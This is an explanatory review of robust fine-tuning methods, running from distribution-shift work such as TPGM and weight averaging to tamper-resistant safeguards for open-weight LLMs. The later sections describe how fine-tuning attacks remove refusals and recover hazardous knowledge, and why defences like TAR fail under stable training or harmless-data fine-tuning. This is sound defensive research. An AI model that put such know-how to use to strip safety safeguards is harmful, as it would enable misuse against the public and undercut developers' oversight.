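Fine-tuning can make a model less accurate on kinds of images it was not tuned on. CLIP, an image model pre-trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of an apple". Tian, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning*, report that one version, ViT-B, classifies 67.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly in this way. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raises this to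 84.20% but lowers accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, from 56.77% to 46.45%. Accuracy on sketches, however, rises from 45.53% to 48.90%.

When a model is fine-tuned on photographs, the training loss does not penalise it for losing features that it needs only for drawings. For example, texture and outline may both identify an animal in photographs. Fine-tuning can then make the model rely more on texture without raising the training loss, and the model fails on a drawing that has no texture. Held-out photographs would not reveal the change, because they contain the same textures.

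### Adversarial robustness during fine-tuning

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked 231 models throughout fine-tuning instead of testing only the finished ones. All started from the same image model, pre-trained on 14 million labelled pictures. They compared seven fine-tuning strategies. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and linear probing trains only the final classification layer. The other five train a small number of parameters. BitFit changes only the bias terms (constants added within each layer), LoRA adds small matrices to the attention layers, Adapter and Compacter insert small trainable modules, and IA3 rescales internal values.

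On Caltech256, a dataset of photographs of 256 kinds of object, four of the strategies reached about 90% accuracy within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10%. The attack was PGD with a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10, so even the peak is low for such a weak attack. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to features that predict the label well but change under tiny alterations to the image.

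To compare strategies, they plotted the accuracy and robustness of every checkpoint, kept those that no other checkpoint beat on both, and measured the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means a better trade-off.

| Strategy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | Bird species | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
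| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| IA3 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Adapter | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues conclude that BitFit suits simple tasks and Compacter suits harder ones. But BitFit came within 0.01 of Compacter on all three harder datasets, so their table supports using BitFit for both kinds of task at least as well as it supports their conclusion.

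The sixth dataset, DomainNet, contains the same object classes in six styles, including photographs, sketches and clip art. Accuracy on unfamiliar styles rose with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off, with no comparable trade-off. Peak scores were highest for full fine-tuning (73%) and lowest for linear probing (61%). The lack of a trade-off is compatible with the CLIP results because Li and colleagues' models had to learn a new classification layer, so they had no accuracy on DomainNet to lose, whereas CLIP could classify renditions before fine-tuning.

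### A distance limit for each layer

The Trainable Projected Gradient Method (TPGM), which Tian and colleagues propose, limits how far each layer may move from its pre-trained weights. With φ₀ for the pre-trained weights, φ for the fine-tuned ones and γₖ for the limit on layer k, the problem is:

minimise over γ the validation loss at φ(γ), where φ(γ) minimises the training loss subject to ‖φₖ − φ₀ₖ‖ ≤ γₖ for every layer k

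ViT-B has 154 groups of parameters, each with its own limit. Trying every combination of just two values per limit would take more than 10⁴⁵ training runs, so TPGM learns the limits by gradient descent.

Projection enforces the limits on fine-tuning. If weights move too far, it returns them to the nearest permitted point. Suppose a layer has two weights that start at (1, 2) and reach (4, 6). They have moved by (3, 4), a distance of 5. If the limit is 2, projection keeps two fifths of the movement and gives (2.2, 3.6). If the limit is 6, the weights stay at (4, 6).

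One training round has three steps:

1. Take an ordinary gradient step on training data, ignoring the limits. In the example, this gives (4, 6).
2. Hold these weights fixed, project them with the current limits and compute the loss on validation data. Then adjust the limits to lower that loss.
3. Project the weights from step 1 with the new limits.

In step 2, raising the limit by one unit would move the projected weights by (0.6, 0.8). If the validation loss has slopes of −0.5 and 0.1 in the two weights, its slope with respect to the limit is 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.22, so a slightly larger limit would lower the loss. A gradient step of size 0.5 raises the limit to 2.11, and step 3 then gives weights of (2.27, 3.69).

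This slope captures only part of the inner problem's response. Starting with a different limit would have changed the path of training, but TPGM accounts only for movement along the line between the current and pre-trained weights. It also evaluates each step by its immediate effect on validation data, so it can cancel changes that would have helped later. In one setting, Tian and colleagues found that this caused some underfitting, which they reduced by encouraging similar limits within each block of layers. Updating the limits at every step raised training time from about 29 to 34 hours.

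### Why the limits differ between layers

The learned limits were tighter near the input than near the output. The usual explanation is that early layers detect general features, which a new task can reuse, while later layers are more specialised. The limits were also much tighter when Tian and colleagues used only 10% of the training data.

Their theorem concerns a linear model with more weights than training examples and no errors in the labels. Let ε be the distance between the pre-trained weights and the ideal ones, D the distance moved in fine-tuning, and α the share of that movement that projection keeps. A new input has one component that is a combination of the training inputs, with average size s, and another at right angles to all of them, with average size u. The expected error is then at most:

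(1 − α)εs + (ε + αD)u

Keeping more of the movement reduces the first part of the bound and increases the second. If the pre-trained weights are good, ε is small and a small α gives a better bound. This would explain why early layers have tighter limits, provided their weights are closer to ideal.

However, the bound is a weak justification for TPGM. It is linear in α, so its minimum is at 0 or 1, not at the intermediate values that TPGM learns. Plain gradient descent on this linear model also changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs span. The term αDu then disappears from the argument, and the bound is lowest with no projection. The theorem does not cover shifted data either, because it assumes that new inputs come from the training distribution.

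### Results on drawings and paintings

In the DomainNet experiments, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ResNet-50 on photographs and tested it on sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art. L2-SP, the closest baseline, adds a penalty on the squared distance from the pre-trained weights, with the same strength for every layer. MARS-SP sets one hard limit for all layers. LP-FT trains the classification layer first and then the whole network. Partial fusion trains only the normalisation and classification layers.

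| Method | Photographs, all data | Shifted, all data | Photographs, 10% of data | Shifted, 10% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.93% | 34.18% | 57.35% | 19.10% |
| Linear probing | 52.56% | 21.33% | 47.19% | 18.81% |
| Partial fusion | 78.27% | 36.73% | 71.04% | 29.99% |
| L2-SP | 82.07% | 38.26% | 61.41% | 22.99% |
| MARS-SP | 77.19% | 28.19% | 52.53% | 16.34% |
| LP-FT | 80.82% | 36.81% | 64.11% | 23.64% |
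| TPGM | 83.64% | 39.65% | 73.16% | 30.42% |

With all the data, TPGM beat ordinary fine-tuning by 5.5 points on the shifted sets and L2-SP by 1.4. The lead over L2-SP depends on how TPGM measures distance. In these results, the distance is the largest row sum of absolute changes in a weight matrix. With Euclidean distance, TPGM scored 38.05%, slightly below L2-SP. On a ResNet-50 pre-trained without CLIP's text data, TPGM and LP-FT scored almost the same, at 36.86% and 36.79%.

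With a tenth of the data, TPGM did far better than ordinary fine-tuning, but partial fusion came within half a point of TPGM on the shifted sets. Accuracy on photographs also rose by almost 16 points, so much of the gain probably came from less overfitting, which validation photographs can detect.

### Averaging the weights before and after

A simpler method, WiSE-FT, averages each weight's values from before and after fine-tuning. It uses the same ratio, usually one half, for the whole network. With a ratio of one half, a weight that moved from 1.0 to 1.4 becomes 1.2.

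The table compares the methods on two sizes of CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. The shifted score is the average over ImageNet-R, sketches, and a set of photographs that classifiers often misclassify. TPGM-C adds a penalty that shrinks the limits further.

| Method | ViT-B, ImageNet | ViT-B, shifted | ViT-L, ImageNet | ViT-L, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 67.68% | 44.30% | 75.00% | 60.71% |
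| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.20% | 40.63% | 87.24% | 58.19% |
| Weight averaging | 82.11% | 50.68% | 85.33% | 66.16% |
| TPGM | 84.19% | 48.62% | 87.00% | 65.95% |
| TPGM-C | 82.41% | 51.39% | 86.02% | 66.87% |

The averaged model did better on shifted data than either model it combines. On ViT-B, averaging gained 10 points over ordinary fine-tuning on the shifted sets and lost 2 on ImageNet, while TPGM gained 8 and lost almost nothing. TPGM-C beat averaging on both measures, but by only 0.7 points on the shifted sets.

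For these models, TPGM set the limits only once, after ordinary fine-tuning had finished. The limits therefore did not affect training, and the method amounts to weight averaging with a learned ratio for each group of parameters. The results support using different ratios for different groups, but they do not test the bi-level formulation.

They also show a weakness in the outer loss. The extra shrinkage in TPGM-C raised ViT-B's accuracy on shifted data from 48.62% to 51.39% but lowered its ImageNet accuracy. A validation loss computed on ImageNet reflects only the drop, so solving the outer problem more accurately would not lead to that shrinkage. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) give a broader reason for caution in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*. Across more than 500 models, they found that ordinary accuracy, robustness to shifts, adversarial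 robustness and two measures of the quality of a model's uncertainty estimates were largely independent.

Weight averaging does not always work. It requires the weights on the line between the original and fine-tuned models to perform well, and for the CLIP ResNet-50, accuracy dropped sharply along that line. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Tian, Huang and Kira, 2024) tested averaging on PaliGemma, a three-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Averaging did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all nine shifted test sets. The original model did too, so fine-tuning had lost little ability for averaging to recover.

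### Simpler successors to TPGM

*Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning* (Tian, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduces FTP, which updates the limits without a separate validation set. It uses the gradient from the next training batch, which the optimiser has to compute anyway. On DomainNet with the CLIP ResNet-50, FTP reached 39.94% accuracy on the shifted sets, slightly above TPGM, and each step took 0.68 seconds instead of 1.07.

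The TPGM paper suggested that separately sampled data, such as a validation set, were essential for learning different limits. The FTP paper shows that another training batch can be enough. But both levels then minimise the same loss on the same dataset, so little of the original bi-level problem remains. Tian and colleagues note that validation on held-out training data does not constrain robustness.

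FTP also gained less than averaging on ImageNet. It raised ViT-B's shifted accuracy from 46.98% to 49.65%, while averaging raised it to 55.58% and the two together raised it to 56.22%. These accuracies are means that include a fourth test set of ordinary photographs. The figures for averaging are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the averaging ratios by their test results.

Selective Projection Decay (SPD), the method in the 2024 paper, does not learn limits. For each layer, it checks whether the next downhill step on the training loss points away from the pre-trained weights or back towards them. SPD lets the layer move freely if the step points away, and reduces the layer's distance from its starting point if the step points back. This check uses only the sign of a slope like the −0.22 in the example. SPD scored 50.13% on the same four ImageNet variants, half a point above FTP.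 When models had to mark out objects in images with fog, blur, noise or altered brightness, SPD scored 60.06, FTP 58.45, TPGM 56.96, L2-SP 56.70 and ordinary fine-tuning 44.00.

Tian and colleagues also provide the most direct test of whether a model's distance from its pre-trained weights shows how much ability it has retained. They fine-tuned CLIP on clip art and varied the strength of the penalties. With no penalty, the weights moved by 0.59 and accuracy on other styles was 41.34%. L2-SP reduced the distance to 0.34, but accuracy was about the same, at 41.13%. SPD reached 45.27% at the same distance as L2-SP. Accuracy therefore depended on which layers moved and in which directions.

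Distance in weights is also an imperfect measure of change in behaviour. In a network with ReLU units, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights leaves the output the same, even though the weights move far. For a single linear layer, the FTP paper proves that if the absolute changes in each row of weights sum to at most γ, altering every input value by at most ε can shift the layer's output by at most γε more than it could before fine-tuning. This limits the added sensitivity to small alterations, but it does not guarantee that the model will still recognise a drawing.

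### Correcting a fixed set of adversarial examples

Distance can also be the quantity to minimise. Zhao and Kronqvist (2024), in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, start with a trained network and a few altered images that it misclassifies. They look for the smallest change in the weights that corrects these images without raising the training loss:

minimise ‖φ − φ₀‖² over φ, subject to a correct answer on every altered image and a training loss no higher than at φ₀

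This is a single constrained problem because the altered images stay fixed, whereas in adversarial training the attacker responds to every change in the weights. Zhao and Kronqvist prove that, provided the problem has a solution, some finite set of altered images would be enough to protect every training image that the original network classifies correctly. Each corrected image has a small neighbourhood in which the network's answer is also correct, and finitely many of these neighbourhoods can cover all permitted alterations.

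The number of neighbourhoods needed may be far too large to use. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even if each neighbourhood extended half as far as the perturbation budget in every pixel, covering the alterations of one image would take 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, neighbourhoods.

The algorithm replaces the constraints with linear approximations, solves the resulting problem and adds new approximations at the solution. It has no convergence guarantee, but with 50 altered images, an MNIST network's accuracy under PGD attack rose from 4.02% to 65.94%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 98.55% to 98.46%. Adding 50 such images to ordinary training gave only 5.53% accuracy under PGD attack.

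On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning with 50 altered images raised accuracy under the PGD attack from 30.50% to 43.50%. The 43.50% figure overstates the network's robustness, because the attack took only three steps and accuracy was lower, at 41.36%, under the single-step FGSM attack. Fine-tuning this small network took 19 to 30 hours on a laptop, depending on the number of altered images. Zhao and Kronqvist do not compare the result with adversarial training.

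### Robust fine-tuning across many devices

Jiao, Yang and Huang (2026), in *Federated Soft Poly-Level Learning Over a Distributed Network with Guaranteed Convergence*, combine a distance penalty with adversarial training for data spread over many devices. Their method, FPLL, treats fine-tuning as a problem with three levels:

- the outer problem chooses the strength of a penalty on the squared distance from the pre-trained weights, to lower the validation loss on each device;
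- the middle problem fine-tunes the weights on altered images with that penalty;
- the inner problem alters the images to raise the training loss.

FPLL finds approximate solutions to the lower problems with a few gradient steps and uses quadratic inequalities to keep the variables near them. Devices send gradients to a central server, which searches for an update that lowers the validation loss on every device. The convergence theorem applies to this relaxed problem, not to the exact three-level one.

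The experiments used ten devices, a three-layer network and small images of digits or clothing. Jiao and colleagues pre-trained on one dataset and fine-tuned on another. Their combined score averages accuracy on the pre-training task, on the new task, and on the new task under a seven-step PGD attack. They report that FPLL outperformed every baseline, including ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, two bi-level methods, a three-level method called AFTO, and a method that averages the devices' updates while protecting performance on the earlier task.

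The combined score can hide a serious weakness, since accuracies of 95%, 95% and 20% have the same average as three accuracies of 70%. The outer loss also uses unaltered validation images, so it does not directly measure robustness. AFTO handles three levels too, so FPLL's advantage over it comes from a better solver rather than a better formulation of the problem. The outer problem has only one variable, the strength of the penalty, so trying a few values by hand would be a natural baseline. Jiao and colleagues include neither this baseline nor weight averaging.

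## Training a model to stay safe after others fine-tune it

Limits on how much fine-tuning may change a model, filters such as SEAL, and repairs after fine-tuning all work only if the person doing the fine-tuning accepts them. Someone who downloads a model's published weights and trains the model to give harmful answers can skip all three, so any protection has to be in the weights already. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safety property survives changes to a model's weights.

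### An attacker who can change every weight

The developer is the leader here and chooses the weights θ to release. The follower is a future user who starts from θ, fine-tunes the model on harmful data and ends up with weights φ(θ). The bi-level problem is:

minimise S(φ(θ)) + λU(θ) over θ, where φ(θ) is the result of fine-tuning θ on harmful data

S is low when a model behaves safely, and U is low when it is useful. The developer measures S after the attack and U before it.

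Adversarial training has the same structure, but its attacker may change each colour value in an image by only a small amount. Someone who holds a model's weights can change all of them by any amount, so the only limit is the attacker's effort. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who might fine-tune for 500 steps but will not spend a large fraction of the computation used for pre-training. With that much computation, the attacker could train an unprotected model from scratch.

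The attacker's effort also matters because θ enters the inner problem only as the starting point for training, and the harmful training loss does not depend on it. If that loss had a single minimum and the attacker trained until reaching it, every θ would lead to the same model, and no defence of this kind could work.

A defence that survives a short fine-tuning attack may fail against a longer one, because the effect of the starting weights can fade with training. Suppose a model has one weight, the harmful loss is lowest at 1, and each training step covers a tenth of the remaining distance. After ten steps, a model that started at 0 is at 0.65 and one that started at −1 is at 0.30. After 64 steps, both are within 0.003 of the minimum. Real networks have many minima and many flat directions, so their starting points can matter for longer. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) is about why defences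 against fine-tuning erode under continued training.

### TAR simulates the fine-tuning run

Tamirisa and colleagues call their method tampering attack resistance (TAR). A talk about it, also titled *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describes it as adversarial training in which "the adversary can optimize the parameters instead of the inputs".

TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. To restrict dangerous knowledge, for example, the developer trains the model so that its internal representations of hazardous text resemble random vectors. The second stage then repeats three steps:

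1. Fine-tune copies of the model on harmful data for 64 steps each, with different data for different copies.
2. Compute the safety loss S on each fine-tuned copy, along with its gradient.
3. Apply the average of these gradients to the original weights, together with the gradient of U.

The usefulness loss U combines the usual language-modelling loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's internal representations of that text.

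Step 3 is a first-order update, which treats the fine-tuned weights as θ plus a fixed displacement. It therefore assumes that moving θ by 0.1 also moves the fine-tuned weights by 0.1. In the one-weight example, the result of 64 steps would actually move by about 0.0001. In a flatter direction, where each step covers only a thousandth of the remaining distance, it would move by 0.094. The approximation is therefore accurate only in flat directions, but it saves a lot of computation because the exact derivative would require differentiating through all 64 steps.

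Tamirisa and colleagues tried setting S to the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed, which makes this a min-max problem. The model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply in the first few steps, but the loss was low again later in the run. They had more success with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over many possible next words. Training for high entropy on hazardous text eventually defeated the simulated attacker throughout the run. For refusals, S is a preference loss that favours a refusal over a harmful answer. With both entropy and the preference loss, the two players have different losses, so the problem is properly bi-level.

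### What TAR achieved in its own tests

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks without asking for the hazardous details. Random guessing scores 25%. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning attacks, averaged over 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects. General knowledge is accuracy on unrelated questions from MMLU, a broad academic test. RMU is an earlier method that disrupts the model's internal representations of hazardous text without simulating attacks.

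| Subject and method | General knowledge | Hazardous knowledge, before | Hazardous knowledge, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, no defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biosecurity, RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biosecurity, TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security, no defence | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemical security, RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemical security, TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
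| Cybersecurity, no defence | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

Fine-tuning undid almost all of RMU's effect but, on average, little of TAR's. However, TAR lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 points, averaged over the three subjects.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. Across five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues report that protection varied when the attacker trained only a small number of parameters or used settings unlike those simulated in training.

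### Booster penalises the gain from one harmful step

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate a much shorter attack. They have in mind companies that fine-tune models for customers. Let h be the loss on harmful answers and θ′ the weights after one simulated harmful step. Booster adds a penalty to the ordinary safety-training loss S:

minimise S(θ) + λ[h(θ) − h(θ′)] over θ

The penalty is 0.8λ if the step lowers the harmful loss from 3.0 to 2.2, but only 0.1λ if it lowers the loss to 2.9. Training therefore favours weights from which one harmful step reduces the harmful loss only slightly. A model that already gives harmful answers would also have a small penalty, because h is already too low to fall much, but S rules that out.

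Huang and colleagues report that Booster made fine-tuned models less harmful and preserved their performance on the customers' tasks. However, the penalty covers only the first step, and a loss can be nearly flat around θ but fall steeply further away. Catastrophic overfitting in image classifiers showed how readily an outer optimiser exploits an inner problem that covers only one step.

### AntiDote trains a network to play the attacker

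*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) replaces the simulated fine-tuning with a second neural network. For each harmful request, this network takes the internal activations of the model under training and produces a LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices that modify a layer's weights. Generating an adapter takes one pass through the network instead of a training run.

Let m be the log-probability of a safe answer minus that of a harmful one, with the adapter in place. Training alternates between two phases:

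- the attacking network learns to minimise the average of log(1 + eᵐ), which makes harmful answers more likely;
- the defending model learns to minimise the average of log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which makes safe answers more likely, plus a loss that preserves its general abilities.

The second loss combines a language-modelling loss with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. Sanyal and colleagues compute both without the adapter so that the attack does not distort the measure of usefulness.

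When m is 2, the attacker's loss is 2.13 and the defender's is 0.13. When m is −2, the two values swap. For a single request, the attacker and defender therefore have exactly opposite goals. Averaged over many requests, however, the attacker's loss gives more weight to requests the model still handles safely, and the defender's to those it does not. Sanyal and colleagues start from a min-max problem, but the game they train has two distinct losses.

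The adapter is a differentiable function of the model's activations, so AntiDote can account for how the attacker responds to changes in the model, which TAR's first-order update ignores. But the network's response may differ from what fine-tuning would do. The network can produce a different adapter for each request, while a fine-tuned model uses the same weights for every request. Fine-tuning all the weights can also produce changes that no small adapter can represent. AntiDote therefore protects against fine-tuning only if resistance to the network's adapters carries over to it.

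Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote on ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They report that it was up to 27.4% more robust than competing methods and lowered performance on general tests by less than 0.5%. The 52 attacks in their evaluation include misleading prompts and manipulation of internal activations as well as changes to the weights, so the overall score measures more than tamper resistance.

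### PATCHER reuses a long attack

A realistic attack may run for hundreds or thousands of steps, and simulating it afresh for every defensive update would take too much computation. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which simulates a long attack once and reuses the result. Each round has two stages:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps. Subtract the original weights from the new ones to get the attack vector δ.
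2. Train the original model for 1,000 steps on safe answers to harmful requests, with δ fixed.

In the second stage, the model minimises:

αL(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L(θ)

L is the loss on safe answers. With α = ½, the model has to give these answers equally well with its own weights and with the attack vector added. Fifteen rounds of 300 attack steps each need 4,500 attack steps in total, whereas running a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defensive steps would need 4.5 million.

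PATCHER also uses a first-order update, so it ignores how δ would respond to a change in θ. Two theorems bound the resulting error in the gradient, relative to the size of the true gradient. The first concerns a mismatch in length between the simulated attack, with T_train steps, and the real one, with T_test steps. For a small step size η, the error is at most about:

η[M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)]

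M₋ and M₊ are the largest curvatures of the harmful and safe losses, and G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. The first term comes from ignoring the attacker's response and grows with the length of the real attack. The second comes from stopping the simulation early, because the safe gradient keeps changing as the attack continues. If M₋, M₊ and G are all 1, η is 0.0001 and the real attack has 1,000 steps, a 100-step simulation gives a bound of 0.19. A 900-step simulation reduces it to 0.11.

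The second theorem covers reusing an attack vector after k defensive steps, when it is out of date. For an attack of T steps, this adds about η²M₋M₊Tk to the bound. The extra term contains η² because the defence moves the weights only slightly, the attack vector changes only slightly per unit of that movement, and these two effects multiply. With the same numbers, reusing a 1,000-step attack for 100 defensive steps adds 0.001.

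These bounds explain the design better than they predict the experimental results. The attack in the main experiments had 2,000 steps, so lengthening the simulation from 50 steps to 300 shrinks the second term of the first bound by only 13% and leaves the first term unchanged. Yet robustness improved quickly over that range. Most of the real attack's steps used harmless data, so the effective mismatch may have been smaller than the difference in step counts. The theorems also assume plain gradient descent, while the experiments used an adaptive optimiser.

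PATCHER was more robust when it reused each vector for fewer steps. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, attack success after fine-tuning was 8.8% with 200 steps per vector, 11.0% with 500 and 18.2% with 1,000. The main results use 1,000 steps, which was the least robust of these settings but needs the least computation.

### How PATCHER compares with its rivals

PATCHER's developers compared the methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. They first taught it to follow instructions without any safety training, then applied each defence. The attack fine-tuned all the model's weights on a mixture of school mathematics and harmful exchanges. The simplest baseline, ordinary safety training, trains the model on safe answers without simulating an attack.

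The table shows attack success rates after fine-tuning with harmful exchanges from BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and Toxic-DPO. PATCHER's simulated attacks also used examples from BeaverTails, but different ones. They used no data from the other two collections.

| Method | AdvBench, BeaverTails attack | HEx-PHI, BeaverTails attack | AdvBench, PKU-SafeRLHF attack | AdvBench, Toxic-DPO attack | HEx-PHI, Toxic-DPO attack |
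|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 58.6% | 70.4% | 76.1% | 71.1% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 63.9% | 68.2% | 77.7% | 67.9% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 93.5% | 92.1% | 97.0% | 92.8% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 26.5% | 37.1% | 71.4% | 57.3% |

PATCHER did far better than the other methods when the attack resembled the one in training. But its lead over ordinary safety training on AdvBench shrank from 37.8 points to 4.7 when the attack used Toxic-DPO, and a 4.7-point lead is small given the variation between the five runs. PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long when the attack and defence ran in parallel on separate hardware.

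The size of the lead also depends on which judge is used to identify harmful answers. The main results use a single language model, Qwen3-Max. With four other judges, PATCHER's lead over ordinary safety training after the BeaverTails attack was between 5.5 and 9.2 points on AdvBench. On HEx-PHI it was between 0.8 and 4.7 points, compared with 32.1 points under Qwen3-Max. PATCHER still had the lowest average under every judge. A student checked the 54 AdvBench answers that Qwen3-Max had marked as harmful and judged 42 of them harmful, so Qwen3-Max's labels are informative but not precise enough to establish the size of the lead.

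The developers of a rival method tested TAR as a baseline and reported an attack success rate above 90%, far worse than with ordinary safety training. This result may reflect their set-up more than TAR itself, because the settings they describe differ from TAR's own recipe for refusals. They gave the tamper-resistance loss a weight of 4.0, where Tamirisa and colleagues used 0.1, and ran 250 outer steps instead of 100. The original recipe also starts from a model that already refuses harmful requests.

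A test on Llama-3-8B is fairer to TAR because it used weights that TAR's developers released. On AdvBench, attacks succeeded 80.8% of the time against TAR and 90.7% against ordinary safety training, and they still succeeded 56.4% of the time against PATCHER. TAR also beat ordinary safety training on HEx-PHI but did worse on BeaverTails. PATCHER did best on all three.

The PATCHER paper also reports a search for attacks that would defeat the method. One change of training settings raised the average attack success rate on the small Qwen model to 64.4%, compared with 79.9% for ordinary safety training. In four tests where the attacker used a different training objective, PATCHER did better than ordinary safety training in two and worse in the other two. The attacks simulated during PATCHER's training had all used the same objective, so these tests posed an inner problem that the training had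 not covered.

### Re-testing TAR with different random seeds

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined TAR's biosecurity model in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used updated weights at the request of TAR's developers. They first repeated three of the original attacks with the original code, running each attack five times with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) each time.

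The published results fell within the range of the new ones, so the original measurements were sound. But the most successful run of each attack brought accuracy on the biosecurity questions above 60%, close to the undefended model's. Two of these attacks had failed completely in the original tests, and the third had reached only about 45%. The best of several runs is the relevant figure because an attacker can try again with little effort.

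The attacks also succeeded more consistently with a widely used training library than with TAR's own code. Qi and colleagues traced much of TAR's protection to the start of fine-tuning, when very large gradients make the loss jump and may damage the model. With more stable training settings, the jump largely disappeared and the model recovered most of its accuracy.

This resembles catastrophic overfitting. The outer optimiser can lower its loss by making the simulated attacker's training unstable, without removing anything from the model. That protection fails against an attacker whose training is stable. Tamirisa and colleagues chose entropy partly to avoid a defence that worked only in the first few steps. The re-test suggests that the change solved this problem only for the simulated attacks.

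Fine-tuning on harmless biology text also restored much of the model's score on hazardous questions. Such text should not teach the missing material, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. TAR shares this weakness with other methods for removing knowledge. An earlier version of the weights revealed some of the knowledge even without fine-tuning. It scored at chance in the standard question format but above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in a chat format. The update fixed this but made the model overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

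Qi and colleagues also object to how the original paper averaged its results. Most of the biosecurity attacks were variations of one type of fine-tuning on one dataset. If 25 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and one restores it to 70%, the average is 26.7%, which makes the safeguard look effective even though an attacker needs only one attack that works. In the original tests, an attack that trained a small number of parameters had already largely broken the safeguard.

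### How TAR's developers responded

The revised TAR paper makes narrower claims. The version that Qi and colleagues quote claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps and reported tests against 28 attackers. The revision claims resistance to hundreds of steps and reports tests against 26. It also acknowledges that protection depends on which attacks the developer simulates.

Tamirisa and colleagues maintain that TAR withstands many more attacks than earlier safeguards, and that targeted patches can fix particular weaknesses. Patching is less useful for published weights than for a model that stays on a company's servers, because people who have downloaded the old version can keep it. Qi and colleagues accept that defences like TAR may still make some attacks require more resources, but argue that developers should specify which attacks a defence covers, much as a safe's rating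 specifies which tools it can withstand and for how long.

### A broader test of tamper resistance

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, five of which had published defences, against nine kinds of attack. For each model and attack, they searched over 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that preserved the model's abilities. They counted abilities as preserved if accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by no more than a tenth of its original value. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

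The most damaging attack on each of the 21 models produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. For TAR's released weights, this score was 0.12 lower than for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which reached 0.88. But even before any attack, TAR's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Since the harmfulness score is higher for specific and convincing answers, some of TAR's apparent resistance may be due to the model being less capable.

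Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences, using the settings from the original papers. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the scores of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with Booster were within 0.04 of their scores without a defence. TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

Default settings might put a defence at a disadvantage, so the team also tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a weakened attack that used a short training run and few harmful examples. The table shows harmfulness after that attack.

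| Model and tuned defence | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B, Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Against the full-strength attack, every score was at least 0.82, with or without tuning. The team did not tune the defences against that version, so better settings may exist. The results still suggest that such defences could help a company that fine-tunes models for customers. The company can limit the length of training and screen out most harmful data, which leaves only a weak attack to resist, whereas someone with a downloaded model faces no such limits.

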